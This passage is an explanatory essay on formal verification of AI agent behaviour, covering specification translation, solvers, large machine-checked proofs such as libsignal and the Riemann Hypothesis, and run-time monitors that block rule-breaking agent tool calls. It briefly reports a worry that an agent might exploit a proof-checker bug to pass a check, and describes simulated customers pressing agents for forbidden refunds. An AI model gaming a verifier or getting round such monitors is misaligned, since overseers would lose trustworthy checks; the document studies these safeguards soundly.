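A program can provably obey this rule and still give refunds to the wrong people. Suppose the desk's software has a flag that starts as false, becomes true when the desk identifies anyone, and never changes back. The payment tool works only if the flag is true. Every refund then comes after some identification, as the formula requires, so a sound verifier will accept the software. But once the first customer has identified himself, the desk will refund anyone's ticket to whoever asks.

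For T1, the correct formula names both the ticket and its owner:

G(refund_T1 → once identify_Ana)

### Ways of checking meaning

If a correct formula is available, an equivalence check shows whether the translation matches it. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines two formulas as equivalent when exactly the same runs satisfy both, and tests this with a program called Spot. Two formulas therefore differ if any run satisfies one and violates the other. For the refund rule, "identify Ben, refund T1" is such a run. But researchers have correct formulas only because they wrote them for their benchmarks, and an airline that already had one would not need the translation.

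The two formulas must also use the same symbols. Before a program can compare the two versions of the refund rule, somebody has to specify that "identify" means "identify_Ana or identify_Ben". *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) notes that a good translation may use different names from the reference. In its evaluation, a language model judges every formula that does not exactly match the reference.

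Judgement by a language model needs no reference formula, so it is also the usual method outside benchmarks. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, about the rate expected by chance. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Wrong rejections do damage because the repair step then changes a correct translation. On one set of 60 problems, repair reduced the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. The critic in those experiments was GPT-4.1-mini. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were used instead, repair never lowered the rate of semantic correctness.

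Another method is to translate the formula back into prose and show it to the person who wrote the policy. The faulty refund rule might come back as "The desk gives a refund only if it has already identified the customer", which any manager would approve. The words "the customer" hide the mistake, as they did in the original policy. "Every refund comes after at least one identification" would be more accurate, but the manager would still have to notice that this doesn't require the person identified to be the one receiving the refund.

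Newcomb and Ochoa asked their models to explain which phrase of the requirement became which part of the formula. They also describe NL2Spec, an earlier tool that displays these partial translations and lets the user correct one without rewriting the whole formula. In the refund rule, a user who noticed that the translation of "identifying the customer" left out "the customer" could fix just that part. Another program they mention draws a formula as a timeline. For the refund rule, it would show an identification followed by a refund, which would look right unless the drawing included the customers' names.

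A program can also generate several translations and compare them. Newcomb and Ochoa generated five translations of each requirement and measured consistency as the share of the ten possible pairs that agree. If four formulas are the same and one differs, the score is 6/10. Disagreement often means that the request is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, since a model translating the same sentence five times can make the same mistake each time. For example, the refund rule gets a perfect score if all five translations use plain "identify".

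Test cases catch some of these errors. Someone writes a few short runs, marks each as acceptable or not, and checks whether the formula classifies them the same way. *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024) proposes this for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, on the grounds that nobody can prove a specification correct. Tests with one customer would never expose the error in the refund rule, but a sensible test with two would.

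The most direct way to check a translation is to ask the user about a specific case: "Ben identified himself this morning. May the desk now refund Ana's ticket to someone it has not identified?" The manager can answer this without knowing any logic, but choosing that question out of thousands is difficult. If two candidate translations differ, a solver can find a run on which they disagree and turn it into a question. This method can't reveal a fault that every candidate shares. People also tire of questions, and they would soon stop using an agent that asked 30 of them before booking a trip.

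### Vacuous specifications

A *vacuous* specification is one that every system satisfies, so proving it gives no information about the system. G(refund → refund) is an obvious example, which a solver can detect by finding that no run violates it.

A formula can also restrict behavior in general but be vacuous for a particular system. Suppose the translation is G(issue_refund → once identify_Ana), but the desk's software records the event as "refund". Then "issue_refund" is never true, so the condition never applies and the verifier will accept any agent, including one that gives everyone a refund.

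Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. A rule that covers only tickets booked both within the last 24 hours and more than a week ago covers no tickets. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, a translator can give a theorem contradictory hypotheses. Every conclusion then follows, and a program that searches for proofs will succeed without addressing the original problem.

One remedy is to check with the verifier whether the triggering event can occur in the model. Another is to replace the part of the formula that should matter with "false" and run the proof again. Here, that gives G(refund → false), which means that the desk never gives a refund. If the verifier still proves it, the first proof did not depend on the requirement to identify Ana. Even specialists often make such mistakes. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of specifications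 passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new chip design.

These tests find empty formulas but not wrong ones. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* checks that each formula is well-formed, that some run can satisfy it and that it is not trivial. Of its outputs, 86.2% passed all three checks but only 27.8% were correct, so at most a third of those that passed had the right meaning. The faulty refund rule would also pass. It is not trivial, because a refund before the day's first identification violates it.

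### Tools for company policies

Some companies now sell this kind of translation. Amazon Web Services made its Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy or refund rules, and a language model extracts variables and logical rules from it. The customer can read, edit and test these rules. When a chatbot later answers a question, the tool translates the answer into the same variables, and a solver checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules. If several translations of an answer disagree, the tool can report the answer as ambiguous.

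Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is its own figure for the best case. An airline would need to know how often the tool errs on the airline's policies and its customers' wording. The tool has to translate both the policy and each answer correctly. A mistake in translating the policy is more serious because it affects every later check, but it is also easier to find because the translated rules remain available for someone to read.

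### Whether there is anything to translate

All these methods assume that people know what they want and only have to express it formally. Dodds argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, that this is false for most systems. He distinguishes expensive tasks from difficult ones. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be very expensive, but people know what a compiler should do. Nobody could verify a web browser, however much they spent, because nobody can state precisely what a browser is.

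His best evidence is the PDF format, which is hard to specify even though it has a published standard and many implementations. Users blame the reader program when a document fails to open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. For most files in a large collection, nobody can say whether they are good or bad. Galois spent several years formalising PDF for the American defence research agency DARPA, but the resulting specification neither described how existing readers behave nor established how they should.

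Dodds reports the same trouble with clients. When he asks whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it. The airline might be in this position. If Ana changes her booking on Tuesday, do the 24 hours start again? May her husband collect the refund if he booked both seats? The written policy may not cover these cases, and staff may have been deciding them individually. Any formula settles these questions, so a fluent translation can give the airline a policy that nobody chose. *The Specification Spectrum* describes the general problem as the machine having to guess what the programmer wants, much as programmers used to guess how a library behaved.

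His argument is strongest against *complete* specifications. He accepts that most systems have a core that obeys some formal rule, and he praises the compiler for the programming language Rust, which guarantees only that a program makes no memory errors. The refund rule is a similarly partial specification, since the airline can require identification before payment without deciding everything else its desk should do.

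György and colleagues argue that a language model joined to a symbolic solver is reliable only if the model never makes a translation error. The solver makes no mistakes of its own, but it works on whatever translation it receives. The translator therefore needs *exact learning*, which requires a correct answer on every valid input, whereas ordinary statistical learning aims at good average performance on inputs like the training data. The researchers grant that translating may be easier than solving the whole problem, but they expect examples for training a translator to be harder to find outside mathematics.

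Small error rates add up over many rules. If a translator has a 98% chance of getting each rule right, and errors are independent, it has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of getting every rule right in a 40-rule policy.

An airline can still use a translator that sometimes errs, because it needs only one correct version of one policy and can get there by correcting a flawed draft. The main advantage of an explicit specification over rules that a neural network has absorbed in training is that a person can read it, find the line that contains "identify" without specifying whom, and change it. A solver can also list cases in which two rules conflict. Dodds himself notes the common view among specialists that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs in a system. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?*, a newsletter article, likewise argues that a specification is worth writing even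 when keeping the program consistent with it is impractical.

The reply is persuasive for standing rules. An airline can pay two people to spend a week on a policy that will govern a million refunds, at negligible cost per refund. But a general-purpose agent receives a new request every few minutes, and each needs its own formula. The only person available to check the formula for the mother's birthday trip is her child, who asked an agent for help to save time and probably can't read temporal logic.

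## Proving that a system meets its specification

Even if the airline has found the right formula for its refund rule, someone must still prove that the desk's software obeys the formula in every run the model allows. Until recently, this took so much expert labour that very few programs had a full proof.

### Model checkers, solvers and proof assistants

A *model checker* takes a model with finitely many states and a specification, usually written in temporal logic. It explores every state the model can reach, then either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a run that violates it. For one customer and one ticket, the desk's state can consist of two yes-or-no facts: whether the desk has identified the customer, and whether it has paid.

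1. At the start, both are "no". The agent can identify the customer, which leads to (yes, no). If the payment tool does not check identity, the agent can also pay, which leads to (no, yes).
2. The state (no, yes) breaks the rule, so the checker stops and reports the one-event run "refund".
3. If the tool does check identity, the agent can pay only from (yes, no), which leads to (yes, yes). The checker finds no other states and confirms the rule.

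A *SAT solver* takes a formula made of yes-or-no variables and looks for values that make it true. An SMT solver, such as the one in Agent-C, also handles arithmetic. To verify a program with one, an engineer asks it for a violation. If the desk's code pays when the customer is identified and the ticket is at most 24 hours old, the question is whether any values satisfy

(refund ↔ identified ∧ age ≤ 24) ∧ refund ∧ (¬identified ∨ age > 24)

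The middle part makes "refund" true. The first part then makes "identified" true and the age at most 24. The last part can now be true only if the age is over 24, which the solver's arithmetic component rejects as contradictory. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the code obeys the rule for every possible age. If a programmer had typed 48 in the code instead of 24, the solver would have found a violation, such as an identified customer with a 30-hour-old ticket. On harder formulas, where deduction alone does not settle every variable, the solver guesses a value. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver records the cause to avoid repeating the mistake.

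A *proof assistant* such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof written by a person or an AI system. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Proofs can use induction, so they can cover systems of unlimited size. To prove that the desk never pays an unidentified customer, however many customers come, it is enough to prove that the rule holds before the first event and that no event can break it.

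| Verifier | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checker | a finite model and a temporal formula | explores all reachable states | confirmation, or a run that breaks the rule |
| SAT or SMT solver | one logical formula | deduces, guesses and backtracks | values that satisfy it, "unsatisfiable", or sometimes "unknown" |
| Proof assistant | a theorem and a proof | checks each step | acceptance or rejection |

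A proof assistant may reject a proof even when the theorem is true, but a violating run found by a model checker shows that the model breaks the rule.

### The price of generality

The more a language can express, the harder it is to decide questions in it. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in propositional STRIPS, the version without variables, is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take an enormous amount of time.

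The difficulty is partly that plans can be extremely long. For example, suppose an agent has to turn on every switch in a row that starts with all of them off. It can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those off again. The row works like a binary counter, so turning on three switches takes seven steps, but turning on 40 takes 2⁴⁰ − 1, or about a trillion, although the problem has only 40 operators. A verifier can check each step easily, but there may be too many steps to write down.

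A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for neural networks made of these units, deciding whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given forbidden range is NP-complete. Anyone given such an input can confirm it by running the network, but every known method of finding one, or of showing that none exists, may take exponential time.

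First-order logic, in which a formula can make a claim about every member of an infinite collection, is harder still. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which of its formulas are valid. A search through all possible proofs eventually finds one for any valid formula, but on some invalid formulas it never ends. Rice's theorem similarly shows that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute.

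These results describe the worst case. SAT is also NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. The results also concern finding a certificate, not checking one, so once someone has a proof, however it was found, others can verify it with little computation.

### seL4

The best-known full proof of a program before 2026 was for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which memory and devices other programs may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does only what its abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or writes past the end of a buffer.

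The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines. Klein and colleagues reported that design and programming took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. They estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take about six person-years. The verification uncovered 144 defects that earlier testing and use had missed.

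Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, some 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Thomas Sewell and colleagues later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the binary matches the C code. The hardware still had to be trusted, and the proof's model of it did not include the processor timing effects that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, exploit to read secret data. The proof also does not cover programs that run on top of the kernel, so a badly written airline refund program running on seL4 could still pay the wrong people.

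### Signal's cryptographic code

Google DeepMind published a much larger proof in November 2026. Its subject was libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a team of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal's compiled machine code, without changing the code. The work went roughly as follows:

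1. Agents wrote a description in Lean of AArch64, the instruction set of the processor, including what each instruction does to memory.
2. People and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into Lean specifications. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every one.
3. Agents wrote proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specification.
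4. Agents then audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to look at.

The proof has about 6.5 million lines. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides them into 1.2 million for the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million for the behaviour of individual instructions. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million", so the two counts presumably include different things. The machine code is 560 KB, according to *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026), so there are about 12 lines of proof for every byte.

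Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines, because the proof checker's kernel checks them. But the result also depends on about 26,000 lines that this kernel cannot show to be correct, which contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. These lines are about three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in them could make a valid proof worthless.

Signal keeps changing its encryption keys during a conversation to provide two protections. *Forward secrecy* means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, and *post-compromise security* means that messages become private again after a temporary break-in. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both, along with authentication and the secrecy of the initial handshake, using two standard kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so a message can be read only with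 the right key. A computational proof allows the attacker any efficient algorithm and shows that the attack almost certainly fails if certain cryptographic operations are as strong as people believe.

The verification covered less than many headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the binary was a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that set up one-to-one sessions and exchanged messages. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. There is only a symbolic proof that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer. The proofs rely on assumptions about the low-level cryptographic components and do not cover the rest of the app, so an app could contain the verified library and still have extra code that copied every message to a stranger.

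The proof also leaves out key generation, a serious omission because encryption is useless if an attacker can guess the keys. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* mentions a faulty change to OpenSSL in the Debian operating system that made its keys guessable.

The analysis found no new vulnerabilities. To test whether it could detect old ones, the researchers put two historical bugs back into test binaries. In both cases they obtained a machine-checked proof that the program violated a security theorem. Such a proof is much better evidence of a bug than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents were not good enough to find a proof.

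The work took four weeks, but according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Signal's earlier verification work gave Google a head start, and Google has not disclosed the cost. Bhargavan (2025) describes some of that earlier work in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. His company, Cryspen, began helping Signal analyse the handshake in 2023 and took part in designing a later component from the beginning.

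Smaller projects also report large savings. In a presentation, the Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, said an AI-assisted proof about the programming language Move took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports full verification of a library in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. People first had to supply the contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts. The system then wrote all the internal specifications and proofs by itself.

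Tom's Hardware reports that Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their own effort on specifications. They concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". AI models can help write specifications, but Chaudhuri told *Wired*, as quoted by Xataka, that he does not want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs, like a student who writes the exam. Cryptography is unusual in having published standards to start from. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verifying Microsoft's own library by translating each standard into a formal specification and the code into a model, then proving that they match.

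### The Riemann Hypothesis

Ten days after the Signal announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He did not publish a conventional proof because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

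So in November 2026 nobody, including Alpöge, could vouch for the argument by understanding it. The case for the proof rested almost entirely on software. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the result, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They gave four reasons:

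- **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- **The files compile.** Dozens of people had compiled them and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The theorem is the right one.** Two independent tools compared what Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's definition and found an exact match.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

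A Lean file can also introduce its own axioms, so a careless or dishonest author can assume the conclusion. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. The checks consisted of running ordinary programs, so they did not depend on Claude's opinion, and he published the files so that others could repeat them.

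Sutherland's log also shows that a checker can be sound without being complete. None of the checkers found an error, but two older ones declined the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. Another ran out of steps on five of the 175,187 modules, then accepted them when he raised the limit.

The kernel itself could still have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked. In response, he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem. On Sutherland's machine, it accepted the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

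On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing reflects the prize rules more than any known doubt, since a solution must be published, wait at least two years and win general acceptance. The technical evidence for the hypothesis itself is already very strong. Alpöge also proved a generalised version, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

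Writing formal proofs used to be slow, even for easy mathematics. In Spektrum's article *Beweisprüfer und KI* (2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimated that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks.

Mathematics is the best case for this method because almost all the difficulty is in the proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, and Mathlib's statement of it fits on two lines:

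For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Even here, one condition is needed only because of the formal language. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement must exclude that point. The two lines also depend on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers and of ζ, but mathematicians agree on what those should be and have used them in many other proofs.

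Two of the four links that can fail in a formal check hardly arise for a theorem. A theorem describes no physical situation, so an unexpected event like the moon rising over the radar station can't invalidate it, and nobody has to deploy it. Signal's code needed 26,000 trusted lines, while the Riemann Hypothesis needed two and a shared library. The birthday trip has no agreed statement to prove, and improving machines' ability to prove things would not change that.

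### Proofs about neural networks

A language-model agent is itself a neural network, so the most direct guarantee would be a proof about the network. Consider a very small one, which computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose a network computes *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), and the claim is that *y* ≤ 1 whenever *x* is between 0 and 3. Interval analysis gives [0, 3] for the first term and [0, 2] for the second, so it can show only that *y* is in [−2, 3]. The verifier then splits the problem at the second ReLU. If *x* ≤ 1, that unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* ≥ 1, it outputs *x* − 1, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. This proves the claim, but each further split can double the number of cases.

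Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on 45 networks for an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units that can be active or inactive, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Reluplex avoids considering the two cases separately for most units. The five inputs were physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the specifications could describe real situations. One required the network to advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

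Nobody can define the correct label for every image, so researchers usually prove that an image classifier has *local robustness*, meaning that it gives the same label to every image that differs from a particular one by at most a small amount per pixel. The proof covers infinitely many images, but they all look nearly identical to the original, and the label may be wrong for all of them. A driverless car's camera rarely produces the same image twice, and fog changes pixels by far more than these proofs allow.

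Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. This program computes quick bounds first and splits ReLUs only where the bounds are too loose. The competition's networks have ranged from the aircraft networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but some of the VGG-16 test cases allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to analyse than plain ReLU networks, and the vision transformers in the 2023 competition had fewer than 100,000 weights.

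Even these proofs cover only a mathematical model of the system, and the running system can behave differently. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that, because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, a verifier can approve a network that then misclassifies an image within the range verified as safe.

No comparable proof is known for a frontier language model. Such models are thousands of times larger than VGG-16, but the main obstacle is probably specifying what to prove. A robustness proof could show that changing one word in a message does not change the answer, but often it should, as when Ana writes "don't refund" instead of "do refund". The properties people care about, such as honesty, have no formula in terms of tokens and weights.

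Easier proof-writing may not help as much with networks as it did with libsignal. A programmer usually has a reason for every function, and a proof can follow those reasons, but training gives a network no such explanation. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. When they understood more about how a transformer worked, they could write a shorter proof. Where they found no structure in the weights, they had to bound the possible errors separately, and the errors accumulated. If a frontier model's behaviour has no short explanation, the only proof available to an AI prover may involve too many cases to check.

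### Turning learned skills into verified code

Another option is to train a neural network to perform a task, transfer the skill to an ordinary program, and verify that program. Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2018) did this for simple games and control problems. They trained a decision tree to imitate the network, giving extra weight to situations where a mistake would be serious. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, which is much easier to analyse than a network. They proved that their tree never loses in a simplified version of the video game Pong.

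Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried to extract the program from inside the network. Their system, MIPS, trains a small network on a task such as adding binary numbers, looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in the network's internal states, and searches for formulas that explain how these change. It then writes the formulas as Python code. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to program. The tasks had short algorithms that people already knew.

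Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that this could work for much more capable systems. A powerful AI would learn a task, then write a program that does it and a proof that the program meets its specification. People could then run the program without having to trust the AI. The proofs of 2026 make part of this more credible, because an AI system can now write a program and its proof without anyone examining the system's weights. For the refund desk, a language model could write the code that checks identity and booking time, and a proof assistant could check that the code obeys the airline's rule.

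Not every skill can be put into symbolic form. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document on AI safety research priorities by researchers from many countries, gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that captures how they recognise their own mother. The physicist knows the equations for steering a rocket, but people recognise faces without knowing how they do it.

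A neural network can learn to recognise a particular woman, and someone could copy its weights into a conventional program. But verifying that program would require a formal definition of her face, which is no easier to write than a formal definition of a pedestrian.

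## Checking the plans and actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on the world mostly through tool calls, which a program can inspect even though nobody can yet prove much about the network inside the agent. The program can check a plan before the agent starts, each call just before it runs, or the record after the work is over.

A single *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads events one at a time, can check the refund rule at all three moments. It needs two states, "unidentified" and "identified". It starts in "unidentified" and moves to "identified" when the agent identifies the customer. A refund while it is in "unidentified" breaks the rule. The timing of the check determines what the automaton has to read and what anyone can still do about a violation.

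| Moment | What the checker has | What can follow a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | every path in the plan, but no results | someone repairs the plan before any harm |
| During the run | the events so far and the proposed call | the monitor blocks the call |
| After the run | the complete record | someone reports it and undoes what they can |

### Workflows laid out in advance

Many developers lay out an agent's work as a graph, in which each node is a step and each edge leads to a possible next step. Suppose the refund desk's graph has five nodes: start, sort, identify, refund and end. "Sort" normally leads to "identify", but a developer has added an edge from "sort" straight to "refund" for regular customers. The tool in *Agentproof* checks a graph by searching through pairs, each made of a node and an automaton state:

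1. The search begins at (start, unidentified) and moves to (sort, unidentified).
2. One edge leads to (identify, identified) and then to (refund, identified), which the rule allows.
3. The other edge leads to a refund while the automaton is still in "unidentified". This breaks the rule, so the tool reports the path start, sort, refund.

Five nodes and two states make at most ten pairs, so the search ends even if the graph contains a loop that an agent could follow forever. If the search finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule.

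The checker can also test whether a person approves every use of a sensitive tool, such as payment. It deletes all the human steps from the graph and checks whether the payment step is still reachable. If it is, the agent can reach payment without a person's approval.

Of the 18 workflows tested in *Agentproof*, five had a structural defect, such as a step that drafts an e-mail but has no edge to the step that sends it. Ten, or 55%, failed a rule that requires human approval. These figures do not show how common such mistakes are, because the tool's developers wrote the workflows and deliberately included mistakes. The approval rule was also weak. It required only that a human step exist somewhere in the graph, so a workflow in which a manager approves each refund after the payment would pass. In one of the four frameworks, the tool identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names,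 so it would classify a step called "manager_review" as a language-model step.

The developers also wrote 15 example rules about the order of events. One, labelled "Deploy approval", requires approval after the agent deploys new software, although an organisation would normally want it before. By the tool's definition, the agent breaks this rule only if it deploys a second time before anyone has approved the first, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval complies.

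The search treats every branch as possible, so it can raise false alarms. If the desk's website lets regular customers reach the agent only after they log in, the shortcut to "refund" may be harmless, but the graph does not include the login requirement. *Agentproof* does not measure how often false alarms occur. Its guarantee no longer holds if the agent's software changes the graph during a run and nobody checks the new version.

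### Proposing and checking in a loop

If no developer has laid out the steps, a language model can write a complete plan and a set of critics can check it. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues named this arrangement *LLM-Modulo* in 2024. Some critics are sound programs, such as a validator that simulates a PDDL plan step by step. Others assess style and may be language models. If a critic finds a problem, the language model receives the feedback and tries again, until the critics accept a plan or it runs out of attempts.

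The loop is sound but not complete. Even if the language model is unreliable, any plan the loop returns meets the requirements that the sound critics check, relative to the critics' own model. A poor language model only makes the loop less likely to return a plan.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of the block problems when the researchers replaced the action and object names with misleading ones, although both versions are equally easy for a planner. On a travel-planning benchmark, a later version of the loop raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from about 4% to about 21%.

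Related experiments by the same group tested which part of the loop improves results. When GPT-4 acted as its own critic, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. When a sound checker rejected plans without explaining why, most of the benefit remained. Much of this benefit comes from repeated attempts. For example, a model with a 10% chance of success on each of 15 independent attempts has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of succeeding at least once, and the checker can identify which attempt succeeded.

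Those numbers are out of date. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved almost 98% of the block problems without any loop. The checker is still worth keeping because with it the user knows which plans are right, not just that most of them are.

Newer models can also make better use of a checker's objections. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt tasks from a safety benchmark, told them which formal constraints they had violated, and let them try again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, compared with 85.5% when the feedback came from a language model reasoning step by step in prose. The small model Qwen-7B rose from 30.8% to 49.4% with the formal feedback, so a precise objection helps less if the agent cannot work out how to meet it. The checker was not sound, because a language model supplied some of the facts it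 used. The agents could also redo the whole task, which a real refund desk cannot do after it has paid a stranger.

### Checking each call as the agent makes it

Agent-C, the system that tests tool calls against rules about their order, intervenes while the language model is still writing. Kamath and colleagues describe the process for models whose weights are public:

1. The language model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments one at a time. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
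2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order.
3. It asks the solver whether the history, the proposed call and the rules can all hold together in at least one continuation of the run.
4. If they can, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call, and the language model writes another. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message into the conversation so that the language model can take a different approach.

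Step 3 allows an action that leaves a rule unmet for now, as long as the agent can still meet it later. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent may open a file.

Agent-C needs token probabilities to discard only part of a call, and companies such as OpenAI do not give these to outsiders. For their models, Agent-C discards the whole call and asks again. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of shop tasks within the rules when Agent-C discarded parts of calls, and 36.5% when it discarded whole calls. Discarding parts of calls also used up to 54% fewer output tokens.

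Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5 followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share it completed while following them from 66.1% to 70.6%. The 83.7% covers 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which a simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids. On the ordinary tasks, GPT-5 without Agent-C followed the rules in 91.9% of the shop tasks and 71.3% of the airline tasks.

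The 100% figure largely follows from the design, since Agent-C runs only calls that the solver has approved. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because an agent whose calls are sometimes blocked could easily have completed fewer. But the two headline completion rates do not match the detailed results. Weighted by the number of tasks, GPT-5's shop and airline results average 61.0% without Agent-C and 64.3% with it. The gain is a few percentage points by either set of figures.

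The benefit is clearer when customers are hostile. Agent-C reduced the share of runs at the shop in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request from 29.4% to zero. However, the checking increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds with the open model Qwen3-32B.

### What a monitor can enforce

A run-time monitor can block an agent's call, but it cannot make the agent do something else. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only watch a program and halt it, the only properties it can enforce are safety properties.

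1. The monitor sees one run, up to the present, and has to decide on that evidence alone.
2. Halting a run rules out every way it could have continued. A monitor that never halts an acceptable run must therefore wait until every possible continuation would break the rule.
3. To enforce the rule, the monitor must halt every run that breaks it, and it can do so only at some definite point.

Every violation of an enforceable rule therefore becomes final at a definite point, which is what makes the rule a safety property.

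A monitor can enforce the rule "no refund before identification" by halting the agent when it tries to pay a refund too early. Halting can't enforce "every request eventually gets an answer", because an agent that hasn't answered yet might still do so later. The monitor therefore never has grounds to halt the agent, and halting it would guarantee that no answer comes.

Adding a deadline to the second rule makes it a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the agent still cannot enforce it. If the agent must answer within seven days, the monitor can detect a missed deadline, but it cannot prevent one by halting the agent. A monitor can enforce a safety rule only if it can prevent the event that breaks the rule.

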